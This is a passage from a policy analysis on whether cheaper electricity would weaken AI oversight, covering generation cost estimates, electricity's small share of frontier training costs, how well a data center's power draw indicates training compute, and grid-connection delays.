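| Enhanced geothermal | $107 (Lazard) | $45 | US Department of Energy (target) | 2035 |
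| Small reactors | $214 (Lazard) | $88, for advanced nuclear in general | EIA | Early 2030s |
| Fusion | No commercial plant | About $10 | Helion, a fusion company | 2028 for a first plant, on Helion's schedule |

Ordinary geothermal plants need natural reservoirs of hot water, which are rare. EIA estimates their cost at $40 per megawatt-hour, but expects geothermal power to supply just 1% of US electricity in 2050 because there are so few good sites. Enhanced geothermal systems would avoid this limit by fracturing hot, dry rock and pumping water through it. Lazard's $107 estimate assumes a construction cost of $7,000 per kilowatt, and tax credits would lower the estimate to about $78. The Department of Energy's $45 is a goal it set in 2022, so it is weak evidence of what developers will achieve. EIA says enhanced systems could expand geothermal power well beyond its projection if they prove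 cheap enough.

The two estimates for small reactors are far apart. Lazard used published construction costs for three projects, and it expects none of them to operate before 2030. EIA's lower figure comes from a model and includes tax credits. Even at $88, EIA's model adds little nuclear capacity, and output grows meaningfully only if gas becomes expensive enough to make new reactors worthwhile in the 2040s. The White House has a much more ambitious goal of 400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050. Restarting closed reactors is cheaper, at about $71 by Lazard's estimate, but there are only a few to restart.

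Fusion is the most speculative route to a steep fall in electricity prices. Helion agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft from a plant due to start in 2028, and it has projected an eventual cost of about one cent per kilowatt-hour. No fusion power station is operating yet, so that figure is untested. EIA leaves fusion out of its projections, though it has begun a pilot study. Even if the first plant opened on time, the industry would need to build many more before fusion could affect electricity prices, so a steep fall from fusion before the mid-2030s seems very unlikely.

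### Rising demand could absorb the gains

Cheaper generation might not lower prices if demand grows as fast as supply. PJM's region is the clearest example. The market monitor estimates that data centers were responsible for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in capacity charges over four auctions (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). PJM thinks data center demand could grow by another 70 gigawatts by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). That is nearly half of the capacity it secured for 2028–29.

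In EIA's high-demand scenario, data center servers use 84% more electricity in 2050 than in its main projection. The average cost of generation also rises, because utilities have to build more plants and run existing ones more.

Whether demand absorbs the gains depends on how easily supply can expand. Factories can usually make more solar panels without raising the price, and may even lower it as they gain experience, so extra demand needn't make electricity more expensive. Gas turbines, transmission lines and good geothermal sites are in limited supply, so buyers bid up the price. The US grid in 2026 looks much more like the second case, but that could change if solar power, batteries or enhanced geothermal became easy to build in bulk.

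Demand might also grow more slowly than utilities expect. EconoTimes' *U.S. Power Generation Growth Set to Slow in 2027* (2026) cites an EIA forecast that growth in US generation will slow from 2.7% in 2026 to 1.2% in 2027. A shortage of AI chips would limit how much power data centers could use, whatever it cost. If utilities had already built plants for data centers that never opened, the spare capacity could lower wholesale prices. But delivered prices might not fall, because other customers might still have to pay for the unused plants.

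### Three ways electricity could become cheap

The effect of cheap electricity on AI oversight would depend on who could get it and where. The likelihoods in the table are for a steep fall in price by about 2035, and are rough judgments from the evidence above.

| Case | What gets cheaper | What stays scarce | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap grid power | The delivered price for all large customers on a national grid | Grid connections, substations and AI chips | Low in the United States |
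| Cheap on-site power | Electricity that a data center generates for itself | Suitable sites, generating equipment and AI chips | Moderate, and mostly after 2030 |
| Cheap power in only a few countries | The delivered price in those countries, from the grid or on site | Cheap power elsewhere, and AI chips in countries that face export controls | Highest of the three |

Cheap grid power is the least likely case because it would require much cheaper generation, enough spare capacity to bring down the capacity charge, and controlled transmission costs, all at the same time. US evidence from 2026 points against the first two. Even a breakthrough in the early 2030s would take years to affect the average price, since existing plants would keep supplying most of the power. Solar's cost has fallen 90%, yet EIA forecasts that it will provide only 8% of US electricity in 2026.

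Power generated at the data center could become cheap sooner than grid power. One company can use a new technology without waiting for the whole grid to change, and it can avoid transmission and capacity charges if it doesn't need the grid as backup. Doing without that backup is hard with solar. The reference run draws 42 megawatts around the clock. In PJM's region, where Lazard assumes that panels average 18% of their maximum output, supplying the run would take about 233 megawatts of panels. Batteries would have to hold nearly 600 megawatt-hours to get through a 14-hour night, and much more to get through cloudy weeks. Sunnier places need fewer panels, and cheap batteries would help a lot. Enhanced geothermal plants and small reactors could run day and night, but neither is cheap yet. New gas isn't cheap either, at Lazard's average of $90, and developers choose it mainly to avoid the wait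 for a grid connection.

Cheap power in only a few countries is the most likely case because the conditions for it already exist. Tariffs make the same battery cost more in the United States than in countries that import freely from China. A government can also lend at low interest, which lowers the cost of nuclear power especially, or subsidize electricity, as China has done for some data centers. None of these policies requires a new technology or a worldwide fall in costs. A steep fall is still less certain than a moderate price gap between countries, and a country with cheap power may lack the transmission lines or chips to use it.

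## How much of the cost of training a frontier model is electricity?

Most estimates put electricity at between 2% and 10% of the cost of training a frontier model. The share depends on which other costs are included, how long the chips last and where the power comes from. Because the share is so small, even a steep fall in electricity prices would barely change which models a training-cost threshold covers.

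### Estimates since 2024

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of training 41 models published between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive when it came out. Because a developer can reuse its chips after a training run, the paper counts only the value the chips lost during that run, a method called amortizing the hardware. It assumes that chips lose about 28% of their value each year as newer ones offer more computing per dollar.

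The energy estimate multiplies the chip-hours by the hardware's rated power, the fraction of that power it draws on average (75% for Nvidia's chips), an allowance for cooling and the average industrial price of electricity. Energy was 9% of the combined cost of hardware and energy. The chips made up 44%, the rest of the servers 29% and the network between servers 17%.

The paper also gives a lower figure for energy's share, 2% to 6%, from a broader calculation for only four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. Cottier and colleagues counted the cost of the whole development process, including experiments, failed runs and staff pay. Energy's share was smaller because researchers and engineers accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost.

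Estimates for newer systems are similar. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity to train Grok 4, at a total cost of $490 million. It assumes a power price of $80 to $200 per megawatt-hour, which puts the cost of electricity at $25 million to $62 million, or 5% to 13% of the total. A price of $200 is unusually high, but xAI seems to have run the site mostly on mobile gas turbines, and on-site power usually costs more than grid power.

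Epoch AI has also modeled a typical one-gigawatt site owned by a large American cloud company. The site costs about $8.5 billion a year, and the model's inputs imply an electricity bill of about $590 million, or 7%. If the chips last three years, the annual cost rises to $13 billion and electricity is under 5% of it, while if they last seven, the cost falls to $7 billion and electricity's share is a little over 8%.

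*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, models a 100-megawatt site over twelve years. In the model, electricity costs less than 5% of the site's revenue. Its share of costs would be higher, because a profitable site earns more than it spends, so this figure isn't quite comparable with the others. Doubling the price of electricity would take $441 million, or about 4%, off the site's lifetime value of roughly $10 billion, less than opening a year late would. That value partly depends on a guess about what the site will be worth after twelve years, so the 4% is more useful as a rough guide than as a forecast.

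Phillips-Robins and colleagues also cite the investment firm New Street Research, which estimates that chips and servers lose about seven times as much value each year as the site spends on electricity. By that estimate, electricity is about an eighth of those two costs combined, and a smaller share of the total once the building and staff are included.

### The reference run in dollars

If an H100 costs $2 an hour, including its share of the building, staff and power, the reference run's 70 million chip-hours cost $140 million. If electricity costs $70 per megawatt-hour, slightly more than the average US wholesale price in 2026 plus the capacity charge in PJM's region, the run's 91,000 megawatt-hours cost $6.4 million, or 4.6% of the total. Including cooling would raise the electricity bill to between $7.6 million and $8.9 million, or at most 6.4% of the total.

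| Price of electricity | Electricity bill | Total cost of the run | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 per megawatt-hour | $6.4 million | $140 million | none |
| $35 (50% lower) | $3.2 million | $136.8 million | 2.3% |
| $7 (90% lower) | $0.6 million | $134.3 million | 4.1% |
| Free | $0 | $133.6 million | 4.6% |

The table assumes that whoever owns the chips passes the whole saving on to the developer. If a cloud company kept some of it, the effect would be smaller still.

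Two dollars an hour is also a little low for late 2026. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. That 65-cent increase is about seven times the reference run's electricity cost per chip-hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 by October 2026. At that price, the reference run costs $192 million, of which electricity is 3.3%.

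### When electricity would matter more

If the all-in price of a chip-hour fell to $0.50 while power draw and the price of electricity stayed the same, electricity would still cost nine cents an hour, but that would be 18% of the total. Cutting the price of electricity by 90% would then reduce the total by 16%. Chip-hour prices might fall that far if factories made more chips than buyers wanted. Phillips-Robins and colleagues similarly find that power costs matter more when data centers make thin profits. Electricity also matters more to someone deciding whether to keep running old chips they have already paid for.

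Better chips wouldn't necessarily increase electricity's share of training costs. A new chip usually does more computing per dollar and per watt, so the hardware and electricity costs of a given calculation fall together. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared the two trends and found that they roughly cancel out, but the researchers are not confident, since an error of a few percentage points in either trend would change the result. Electricity's share grows only if hardware gets cheaper per watt, as it would in a chip glut.

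Expensive electricity has a similar effect. The Carnegie Endowment puts industrial power prices in the United Kingdom at about three times the American level. If electricity for the reference run cost $210 per megawatt-hour and all other costs stayed the same, the electricity bill would be $19 million, or 12.5% of a $153 million total. If the price then fell to the American level, the total would fall by about 8%. That saving is meaningful but much smaller than the 38% rise in H100 contract prices over five months.

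### Which runs would drop below a $100 million threshold?

Another legislature could easily revive the $100 million training-cost test from SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act. If electricity made up the same share of costs as in the reference run, a 90% fall in its price would exempt a run that used to cost $104 million, but not one that used to cost $105 million.

To compare this with other changes, we can imagine 100 training runs whose costs are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between $100 million and $1 billion, so that as many cost $100–200 million as $200–400 million.

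| Change | Exempts runs that used to cost up to | Runs exempted, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity 50% cheaper | $102 million | 1 |
| Electricity 90% cheaper | $104 million | 2 |
| One year of progress in chips | $138 million | 14 |
| Everything except electricity at half price | $191 million | 28 |
| One year of progress in algorithms | $300 million | 48 |

The chip row uses the rate of progress that Cottier and colleagues assumed. The algorithm row uses the threefold yearly fall in required compute that Scher and colleagues cite. The algorithm row also assumes that developers want the same capability for less money. Many would rather spend the same amount on a better model, and their runs would then stay above the threshold.

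The even spread of costs is invented. If real runs cluster just above $100 million, all the numbers in the last column would be higher, but their order would stay the same, because any run that cheaper electricity exempts would also be exempt under each of the bigger changes. At these rates, a 90% fall in the price of electricity lowers the cost of a run as much as seven weeks of progress in chips or two weeks of progress in algorithms. It also can't be repeated, since even free power would only exempt runs that cost up to $105 million.

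Market prices can push runs in the other direction, from exempt to covered. At 56% utilization, the reference run needs only 50 million chip-hours. It would have cost $85 million at the H100 contract price of October 2025, which would have left it exempt. At the March 2026 price, it would have cost $118 million and been covered.

### What counts as the cost of training?

A developer that owns its chips can report very different costs for the same training run. If each H100 costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network, the 32,500 chips for the reference run cost $1.3 billion. Cottier and colleagues' method charges the run about $103 million for the chips' lost value if training starts as soon as they arrive. If training starts a year later, the chips have already lost 28% of their value, and the charge falls to about $75 million. Waiting a year could therefore bring a run below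 a $100 million threshold, while free electricity could not lower the cost by a comparable amount. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues put the amortized cost at $40 million and the purchase price of the hardware at $800 million.

SB 1047 avoided this problem by using average cloud prices, but there is no single market price. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists rates from $1.49 an hour at Vast.ai to $6.98 at Microsoft's Azure. At those rates, the reference run would cost between $104 million and $489 million. Averages differ too. EconoTimes reports a median advertised price of $3.53 in the same week that the transaction index stood at $2.74. Large customers also negotiate, and Cottier and colleagues found that quotes from several cloud companies could be well below the list price.

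Subsidies also complicate a rule based on what developers actually spend. Free electricity from a government would lower the reference run's cost by less than 5%, but cheap chips would distort the figure much more. The Carnegie Endowment notes that OpenAI and Anthropic often use computing capacity secured by their investors, Microsoft and Amazon. If an investor charged $1 an hour instead of $2 and took its return in shares, the reference run would officially cost $70 million. A rule based on market prices would ignore both kinds of subsidy.

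Lawmakers also have to decide whether experiments and failed runs count toward the threshold. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as the final training run, with a median of 2.2. For the reference run, this gives a total of $168 million to $560 million. At the median, a project whose final run cost only $45 million would total about $100 million. Counting everything would make the threshold harder to dodge, but someone would have to assign experiments to models, and developers often use the same experiment for several models.

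### Adjusting the threshold as prices change

A legislature could index the threshold to a published price, so that the dollar amount changes automatically. The right index depends on the purpose of the threshold.

If the purpose is to cover training runs above a certain size, it would be simpler to set the threshold in FLOP than in dollars. A dollar threshold would have to follow the price of computing, using the formula $100 million × (current price ÷ price when the law passed). With the H100 contract price as the index, the threshold would have risen from $100 million in October 2025 to $138 million in March 2026, and a training run whose cost rose from $85 million to $118 million would have stayed exempt. But an index of H100 rents doesn't reflect the savings from newer chips, so the index would have to use the price per FLOP. A threshold that followed that price perfectly would always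 correspond to the same amount of compute, which the law could state directly.

If the purpose is to spare small developers, it is better to index the threshold to general inflation, because the threshold then reflects what a company can afford. A training run of any given size would become exempt as computing got cheaper, which is a serious flaw if the law is meant to regulate dangerous models rather than rich companies.

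A legislature could also index only the electricity share of the threshold, 4.6%, to power prices. If those prices fell 90%, a $100 million threshold would drop to $95.9 million. This hardly seems worth doing when two measures of the H100's price in the same week differ by 29%.

Financial markets may eventually supply a better price series. In August, the derivatives exchange operator CME Group (2026) announced plans for futures contracts based on rental indexes for Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips. It planned to launch them on October 5, but Campbell reported in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that they wouldn't have regulatory approval by then. Wong and Graham (2026) report in *The GPU compute index race begins* that other exchanges are working with rival index providers. A law would therefore have to specify which index it uses.

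The CME indexes also leave out cloud giants such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and measure hourly on-demand rents at smaller companies, according to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*. But frontier developers get much of their computing from those giants or from their own data centers, usually on long contracts.

### Would cheap power lead to more computing anyway?

Cheaper electricity might encourage companies to build more data centers and train larger models even if it barely changes the cost of one run, but this effect looks small at current prices. If the price of electricity fell by 90%, a developer with a fixed budget of $140 million could buy 4.3% more computing. Its training cost would still be $140 million, so the run wouldn't drop below a cost threshold.

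Cheaper computing could also lead companies to spend more on it. Suppose they respond strongly, buying 2% more computing for every 1% fall in its cost. The 90% fall in the price of electricity would then lead to about 9% more computing. Epoch AI estimates that the largest site's computing capacity doubles every seven months, a rate at which it grows 9% in less than four weeks.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model also suggests that investors care more about demand than about the price of electricity. In the model, 5% more revenue raises a site's lifetime value by about 8.5%. If a fall in the electricity price has the opposite effect of an equal rise, halving the price would add only about 2.2%. They call electricity subsidies "likely to be money wasted", because a site that gets connected is profitable without them. A Wall Street analyst told them that anyone with power for a chip will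 find customers, "whatever the power costs".

The supply of chips limits the response as well. SemiAnalysis found that cloud companies had sold out of on-demand capacity for every type of AI chip in early 2026. While the shortage lasts, cheaper electricity can't add much computing capacity, and most of the saving goes to cloud companies as profit or to Nvidia through higher chip prices. Over several years, manufacturers could respond by making more chips.

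The argument is much stronger if chips become abundant. At $0.50 per chip-hour, a 90% fall in the price of electricity would let a developer with a fixed budget buy 20% more computing. If companies also responded to the lower price as strongly as in the example above, they would buy 43% more. Some models would then cross a FLOP threshold they would otherwise have stayed below. A dollar threshold might not cover them, because a developer that had planned to spend $99 million could get a 20% larger run for the same amount.

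## How well does a data center's power draw indicate what it can train?

A data center's power draw gives a fairly good estimate of how many AI chips it can run, a rougher estimate of how much computing they can do, and a poor estimate of how capable a model they could produce. The first two estimates come from a simple formula:

Training compute = (power ÷ watts per chip) × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds × share of the chips used for the run

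The formula leaves out capability because developers keep finding ways to get more of it from the same compute. The 20-megawatt threshold in the moratorium bill from Senator Sanders's office is a useful worked example.

### From megawatts to chips

An H100 server draws up to 1,275 watts per chip. Epoch AI estimates that all the computing equipment at a modern site, including network switches and management computers, draws 1.14 times as much as the servers alone. Cooling and other overheads multiply that by 1.2 or 1.4, the same factors used for the reference run. The table applies these factors to 20 megawatts of H100s, with the reference run's 40% utilization and 16-bit arithmetic.

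| What the 20 megawatts has to power | Watts per H100 | H100 chips | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers only | 1,275 | 15,700 | 190 |
| All computing equipment | 1,450 | 13,800 | 210 |
| Whole site, efficient cloud giant | 1,740 | 11,500 | 250 |
| Whole site, most other operators | 2,040 | 9,800 | 300 |

A law therefore has to specify where to measure power. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a paper from the American electricity research institute EPRI, uses a figure of about 1,500 watts per H100. This matches xAI's original Colossus site in Memphis, which had a peak capacity of 150 megawatts for 100,000 chips.

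Epoch AI puts the average power draw of large AI sites at 60–80% of capacity, so a site that averages 20 megawatts probably has a capacity of 25 to 33 megawatts. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (2025) found that estimates based on manufacturers' power ratings were off by 27–37% for H100 servers during training. A model fitted to measurements reduced the error to 11.5%.

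### From chips to computing speed

Newer chips do more computing per watt, so the same amount of power can support more computing each year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) put the improvement at 40% a year, and Epoch AI still gives roughly that rate in late 2026. At the largest sites, computing capacity doubles every seven months and power every ten, which implies a similar improvement in computing per watt of about 43% a year.

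The 40% figure comes from only nine widely used chips and has a confidence interval of 30% to 60%. EPRI also cites an analysis of 47 chips that found 26%. After five years, a 20-megawatt site could do 3.2 times as much computing if efficiency improved 26% a year, 5.4 times as much at 40%, and over ten times as much at 60%. EPRI cites an estimate that chips could become another 50 to 1,000 times more efficient before they reach physical limits, so the trend could continue for a decade or more.

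The number format used in training matters as much as several years of better chips. EPRI noted in 2025 that developers had trained most recent models in 16-bit arithmetic, and it expected them to switch to 8-bit soon. Epoch AI's *Methodology* now assumes that most frontier runs use 8-bit numbers, which doubles an H100's peak speed. This is a one-time gain, though even shorter formats could produce another.

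Both effects show up when we convert the computing-cluster threshold in President Biden's executive order, 10^20 FLOP/s, into megawatts. The figures include all computing equipment but not cooling.

| Hardware | Number format | Megawatts for 10^20 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 147 |
| H100 | 8-bit | 73 |
| H100 | 8-bit with sparsity | 37 |
| Colossus 2, xAI's newer Memphis site | 8-bit | 43 |
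| New Carlisle, with Amazon's own chips | 8-bit | 64 |
| Horinger, with Huawei's chips | 8-bit | 106 |

The last three rows divide each site's power by its computing capacity. Colossus 2, now the largest site on Epoch AI's list, has 1,246 megawatts for about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Its latest expansion added at least 220,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips on just over 400 megawatts, according to a company filing that Epoch AI quotes. Each chip therefore uses about 1.8 kilowatts, more than an H100 needs, but does far more computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia that gets much less computing from each megawatt, with 170 megawatts for only 81,000 H100-equivalents.

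At 40% utilization, 20 megawatts of computing equipment as efficient as Colossus 2's could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 62 days. H100s drawing the same power would take about 210 days in 16-bit arithmetic.

### From computing speed to training compute

Utilization is usually 30–40% in large training runs, according to EPRI, though reported figures for individual models range from 21% to 56%. Training time varies only moderately. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B for 90 days, and xAI may have trained Grok 3 for about 120. Among the recent large models EPRI lists, Falcon-180B trained the longest, at 180 days. EPRI also cites an analysis that puts the longest sensible run at 14 to 15 months. If a run took longer, a competitor could start later with better chips and algorithms and still finish first. In 15 months, the 15,700 H100s in the table's first row would reach about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

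The largest uncertainty is how much of the chips' time goes to other work. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that AI companies split their power roughly equally between training, experiments and inference (running finished models for users). If a 20-megawatt H100 site spent a third of its time on one training run, it would need about 560 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, which is longer than the sensible maximum for a run. Ostrovsky shows that final training runs use under 25% of even the research and development compute budget at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

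A developer can also spread one training run across several sites, so a threshold for individual sites would be easy to avoid. Google has trained Gemini models in data centers in different metropolitan areas, and EPRI reports that companies have synchronized sites 15 to 50 miles apart. Florida's SB 484, which deals with data centers' electricity and water, sets a threshold of 50 megawatts at a single location. According to FSU College of Law's *The 50-Megawatt Threshold*, the law doesn't add up one customer's loads at different locations. That may be sensible for SB 484's purposes, but an AI law with the same wording wouldn't cover a run spread over several 40-megawatt sites.

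Epoch AI's estimates for past models give a sense of how much all this matters in practice.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Power draw (megawatts) | FLOP per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Titan | 4.8 × 10^24 | 10 | 0.5 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 19 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (preview) | 5.2 × 10^25 | 43 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 22 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
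| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | 18 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 110 | 3.2 × 10^24 |

Compute per megawatt varies more than sixfold. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 4 Behemoth and Gemini 1.0 Ultra used almost the same compute, but Behemoth drew more than twice as much power. If each developer had built a site just for its run, a 20-megawatt threshold would have covered Behemoth but not Gemini. It is unclear whether the threshold would have covered GPT-4, because one estimate puts its power draw at 19 megawatts and EPRI's puts it at 22.

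Power draw is more reliable as an upper limit on training compute. An overseer who assumes the best available chips, high utilization and a 15-month run can calculate the most compute a site could put into one model. Power draw doesn't establish a minimum, since a large site might not train anything.

### From training compute to capability

Better algorithms weaken the link between compute and capability faster than better chips weaken the link between power and compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) collects estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls, ranging from threefold to 60-fold a year. At those rates, a developer could match a two-year-old model with between 1/9 and 1/3,600 of the compute used to train it.

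The estimates differ partly because "a given capability" can mean several things. The threefold figure is an average for language models over about a decade. Estimates of progress are higher when they cover only recent years or measure how soon a small model matches a larger one's test scores. Comparing test scores this way also includes gains from better data and from training on the outputs of stronger models.

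Estimates of efficiency gains also depend heavily on which models are compared. EPRI notes that DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, matched or beat Llama 3.1-405B on benchmarks with about a tenth of the compute. DeepSeek-V3 needed around 3 megawatts, while Llama needed 22. Llama had come out only five months earlier, so a trend drawn through those two models would exceed 200-fold a year. More likely, Meta's run was less efficient than the best methods of the time allowed. For an overseer, the slower average trend may be less relevant than the best result anyone achieves, because one efficient developer is enough to make a threshold ineffective.

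Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results, makes power draw harder to interpret. Much of the work is generating attempts at a task, which from outside the data center looks a lot like serving users. EPRI suggests that reinforcement learning may use different computing infrastructure from pre-training and could make distributed training easier.

Capability can also come from compute used after training. A model may do better if it reasons for longer or produces many answers and picks the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that uses more compute to answer. These numbers are illustrative, but the training thresholds that Ansari reviews do leave this loophole, because they don't count inference compute.

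A megawatt threshold covers inference better than a FLOP threshold does, because a site draws power whether its chips are training a model or running one. Barnett points out that if dangerous uses need a great deal of inference, they may be feasible only on large clusters. If they need little, the megawatt threshold loses this advantage, because a finished model can run on a few chips. Hardware is also improving faster for inference than the FLOP/s figures imply. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

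### How much does the price of electricity matter?

Cheaper electricity affects this chain indirectly, through the chips that operators choose. Where power is scarce, they want as much work as possible from each watt. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) explains that work per second divided by power equals work per unit of energy, so saving energy on each task lets a power-limited site serve more users. With plentiful power, an operator could keep old chips longer or buy less efficient ones at a discount. SemiAnalysis similarly argues that Huawei's system design gives up power density because China has abundant electricity.

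Electricity prices alone give operators little incentive to use more efficient chips. An H100 uses about nine cents of electricity an hour at $70 per megawatt-hour. A chip with 1.7 times the performance per watt, roughly the gap between the H100 and Colossus 2, would save less than four cents on the same work, or under 2% of a $2 hourly rental price. Efficiency is valuable mainly because a site with a fixed grid connection can do 70% more computing with the better chips, however cheap electricity is.

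If cheap power did persuade an operator to stay with H100s, its site would draw about 1.7 times as much power as it needed. Chip progress of 40% a year makes that much difference in about 19 months, and algorithmic progress does so in six months or less. Better chips and algorithms also let a developer do more below 20 megawatts, whereas wasteful chips push a site above that level with less computing. Cheap electricity would therefore make a megawatt threshold stricter for AI developers, but the threshold would also cover more sites that pose little risk.

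### The case for and against megawatt thresholds

The best argument for using megawatts is that outsiders can check them early. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the construction time for a gigawatt-scale site at about two years, and much of the evidence appears before any chip runs. Local authorities usually require an air quality permit for backup diesel generators, and the permit lists their number and size. Satellite images later show the substation and cooling equipment. Some large sites now have much less backup power than their peak load, so the permit alone can't establish a site's capacity.

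A data center's total power draw is hard to misstate because others can check it against several sources. Epoch AI compared six estimates for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, based on permits, company statements, cooling equipment and chip counts. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Across all the sites it covers, Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates for computing equipment to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

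No comparable check exists for training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to verify them. A single power figure for a whole site also spares officials from deciding which experiments belong to which model.

The main argument against using power draw as an indicator is that many large users of power aren't training frontier AI. EPRI cites two estimates that AI accounted for only about 15% of data centers' electricity use worldwide in 2024. The share has grown since, but a threshold based purely on power would still cover many ordinary cloud sites. Senator Hawley's *GRID Act* (2026), a bill about how data centers get their power, has a 20-megawatt threshold of this kind. It suits an energy law, since a cloud site burdens the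 grid as much as an AI site does. Epoch AI thinks that even at AI sites, most computing probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

Ansari adds that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling, and that no published study measures how often such a test would raise a false alarm. The test could also miss real training runs, since a site built only to train DeepSeek-V3 would have needed far less than 20 megawatts. A strict threshold would make such misses more common by giving developers a reason to buy the most efficient chips.

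### Could lawmakers fix a megawatt threshold?

The threshold could fall automatically as chips improve. If T is the original threshold and r the yearly improvement in performance per watt, the threshold after n years is T ÷ (1 + r)^n. At 40% a year, 20 megawatts becomes 14 after one year and 3.7 after five. With the other rates above, the five-year figure could be from 1.9 to 6.3 megawatts. A threshold based on new chips would also cover sites whose older chips do less computing per watt. With 3.7 megawatts of H100s, a developer would need about three years to reach 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic.

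Indexing the power threshold to chip efficiency would hold the corresponding training compute constant, but better algorithms would still let developers train more capable models with it. To offset threefold algorithmic progress a year as well, a 20-megawatt threshold would have to fall to about 1.1 megawatts in two years. If lawmakers wanted to regulate only the largest runs, they would have to raise the threshold instead. The power draw of frontier runs has grown 2.2-fold a year, and at that rate the threshold would rise from 20 to about 1,000 megawatts in five years. The right index therefore depends on whether lawmakers want to target dangerous capabilities or the biggest developers.

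A law could instead convert each site's megawatts into FLOP/s based on the chips installed there. But operators would then have to declare their chips, so the law might as well set the threshold in FLOP/s and use megawatts to check the declarations.

The Senate moratorium bill adds a test of rack power or liquid cooling to its 20-megawatt threshold. The test would exclude many ordinary cloud sites, because AI servers are unusually dense and hot. But officials would lose some early warning, since satellite images can show cooling units but not the power supply to a single rack. Some AI buildings also lack obvious external cooling. Epoch AI says Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips without visible fans, though it expects such designs to become less practical as chips get denser.

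The most promising fix is to use power draw only to decide which companies to question. Caltech's *Annotated state legislation on data center reporting* includes a California proposal that would apply to sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment. That threshold would be far too low for a construction ban, but it would be reasonable for requiring a short form about a site's chips, main users and largest computing jobs. Because a false alarm would mean only some paperwork for an ordinary cloud company, lawmakers could set the threshold low enough to cover efficient developers too.

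A threshold of around 5 megawatts seems a defensible starting point for AI oversight. With hardware as efficient as Colossus 2's, 5 megawatts of computing equipment could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 250 days. Regulators would need to combine sites under common control and review the threshold every year or two. They would still miss a run like DeepSeek-V3's unless the developer had other sites, and they would need another way to catch false answers on the form. Legal duties could then depend on training compute or tests of the model, with power draw used only to identify which operators to ask.

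## Would cheaper electricity shorten the wait for grid connections and permits?

Cheaper electricity probably wouldn't shorten the wait for a grid connection and might lengthen it. A data center must wait for engineers to study its effect on the grid, manufacturers to deliver equipment and officials to approve the work, and a lower electricity price speeds up none of these steps. The main exception is cheap power that a developer can generate on site, which could let the developer skip much of the wait and some of the paperwork that an overseer might want to see.

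### How a data center gets connected

In the United States, a developer usually starts by asking the local utility for power. *Understanding Large Load Interconnection*, a guide from the energy research nonprofit RMI, says the first step is a rough check of whether the local distribution network can serve the site. It usually can't if the site needs more than about 20 megawatts, and the site then has to connect to the high-voltage transmission grid. The reference run, at 51 to 59 megawatts including cooling, is well above that level.

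The developer then files a formal request, sometimes with a fee. The company that runs the transmission lines carries out three increasingly detailed studies, which *Practical Guidance and Considerations for Large Load Interconnections* lists in order. A feasibility study checks for obvious problems, such as a line that would overload. A system impact study simulates how the grid would behave with the new load, including when another part of the grid fails. A facilities study determines what equipment the connection needs, what it will cost and how long it will take.

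If the developer accepts the result, the two sides sign an agreement and construction starts. This can mean a new substation, new transformers or miles of new line. The utility switches the power on, a step called energization, only after engineers have tested the equipment. Large sites often get their power in stages.

*Power from the Grid* puts the delay for large users at two to five years, much of it for construction. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a report for the US Congress, notes that grid infrastructure typically takes several years longer to build than a data center.

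A shortage of transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, causes much of the delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the wait for a large one averages more than two years in North America and can reach five, whereas before the COVID-19 pandemic it was one year. Manufacturers build each large transformer to order, and they are short of skilled workers.

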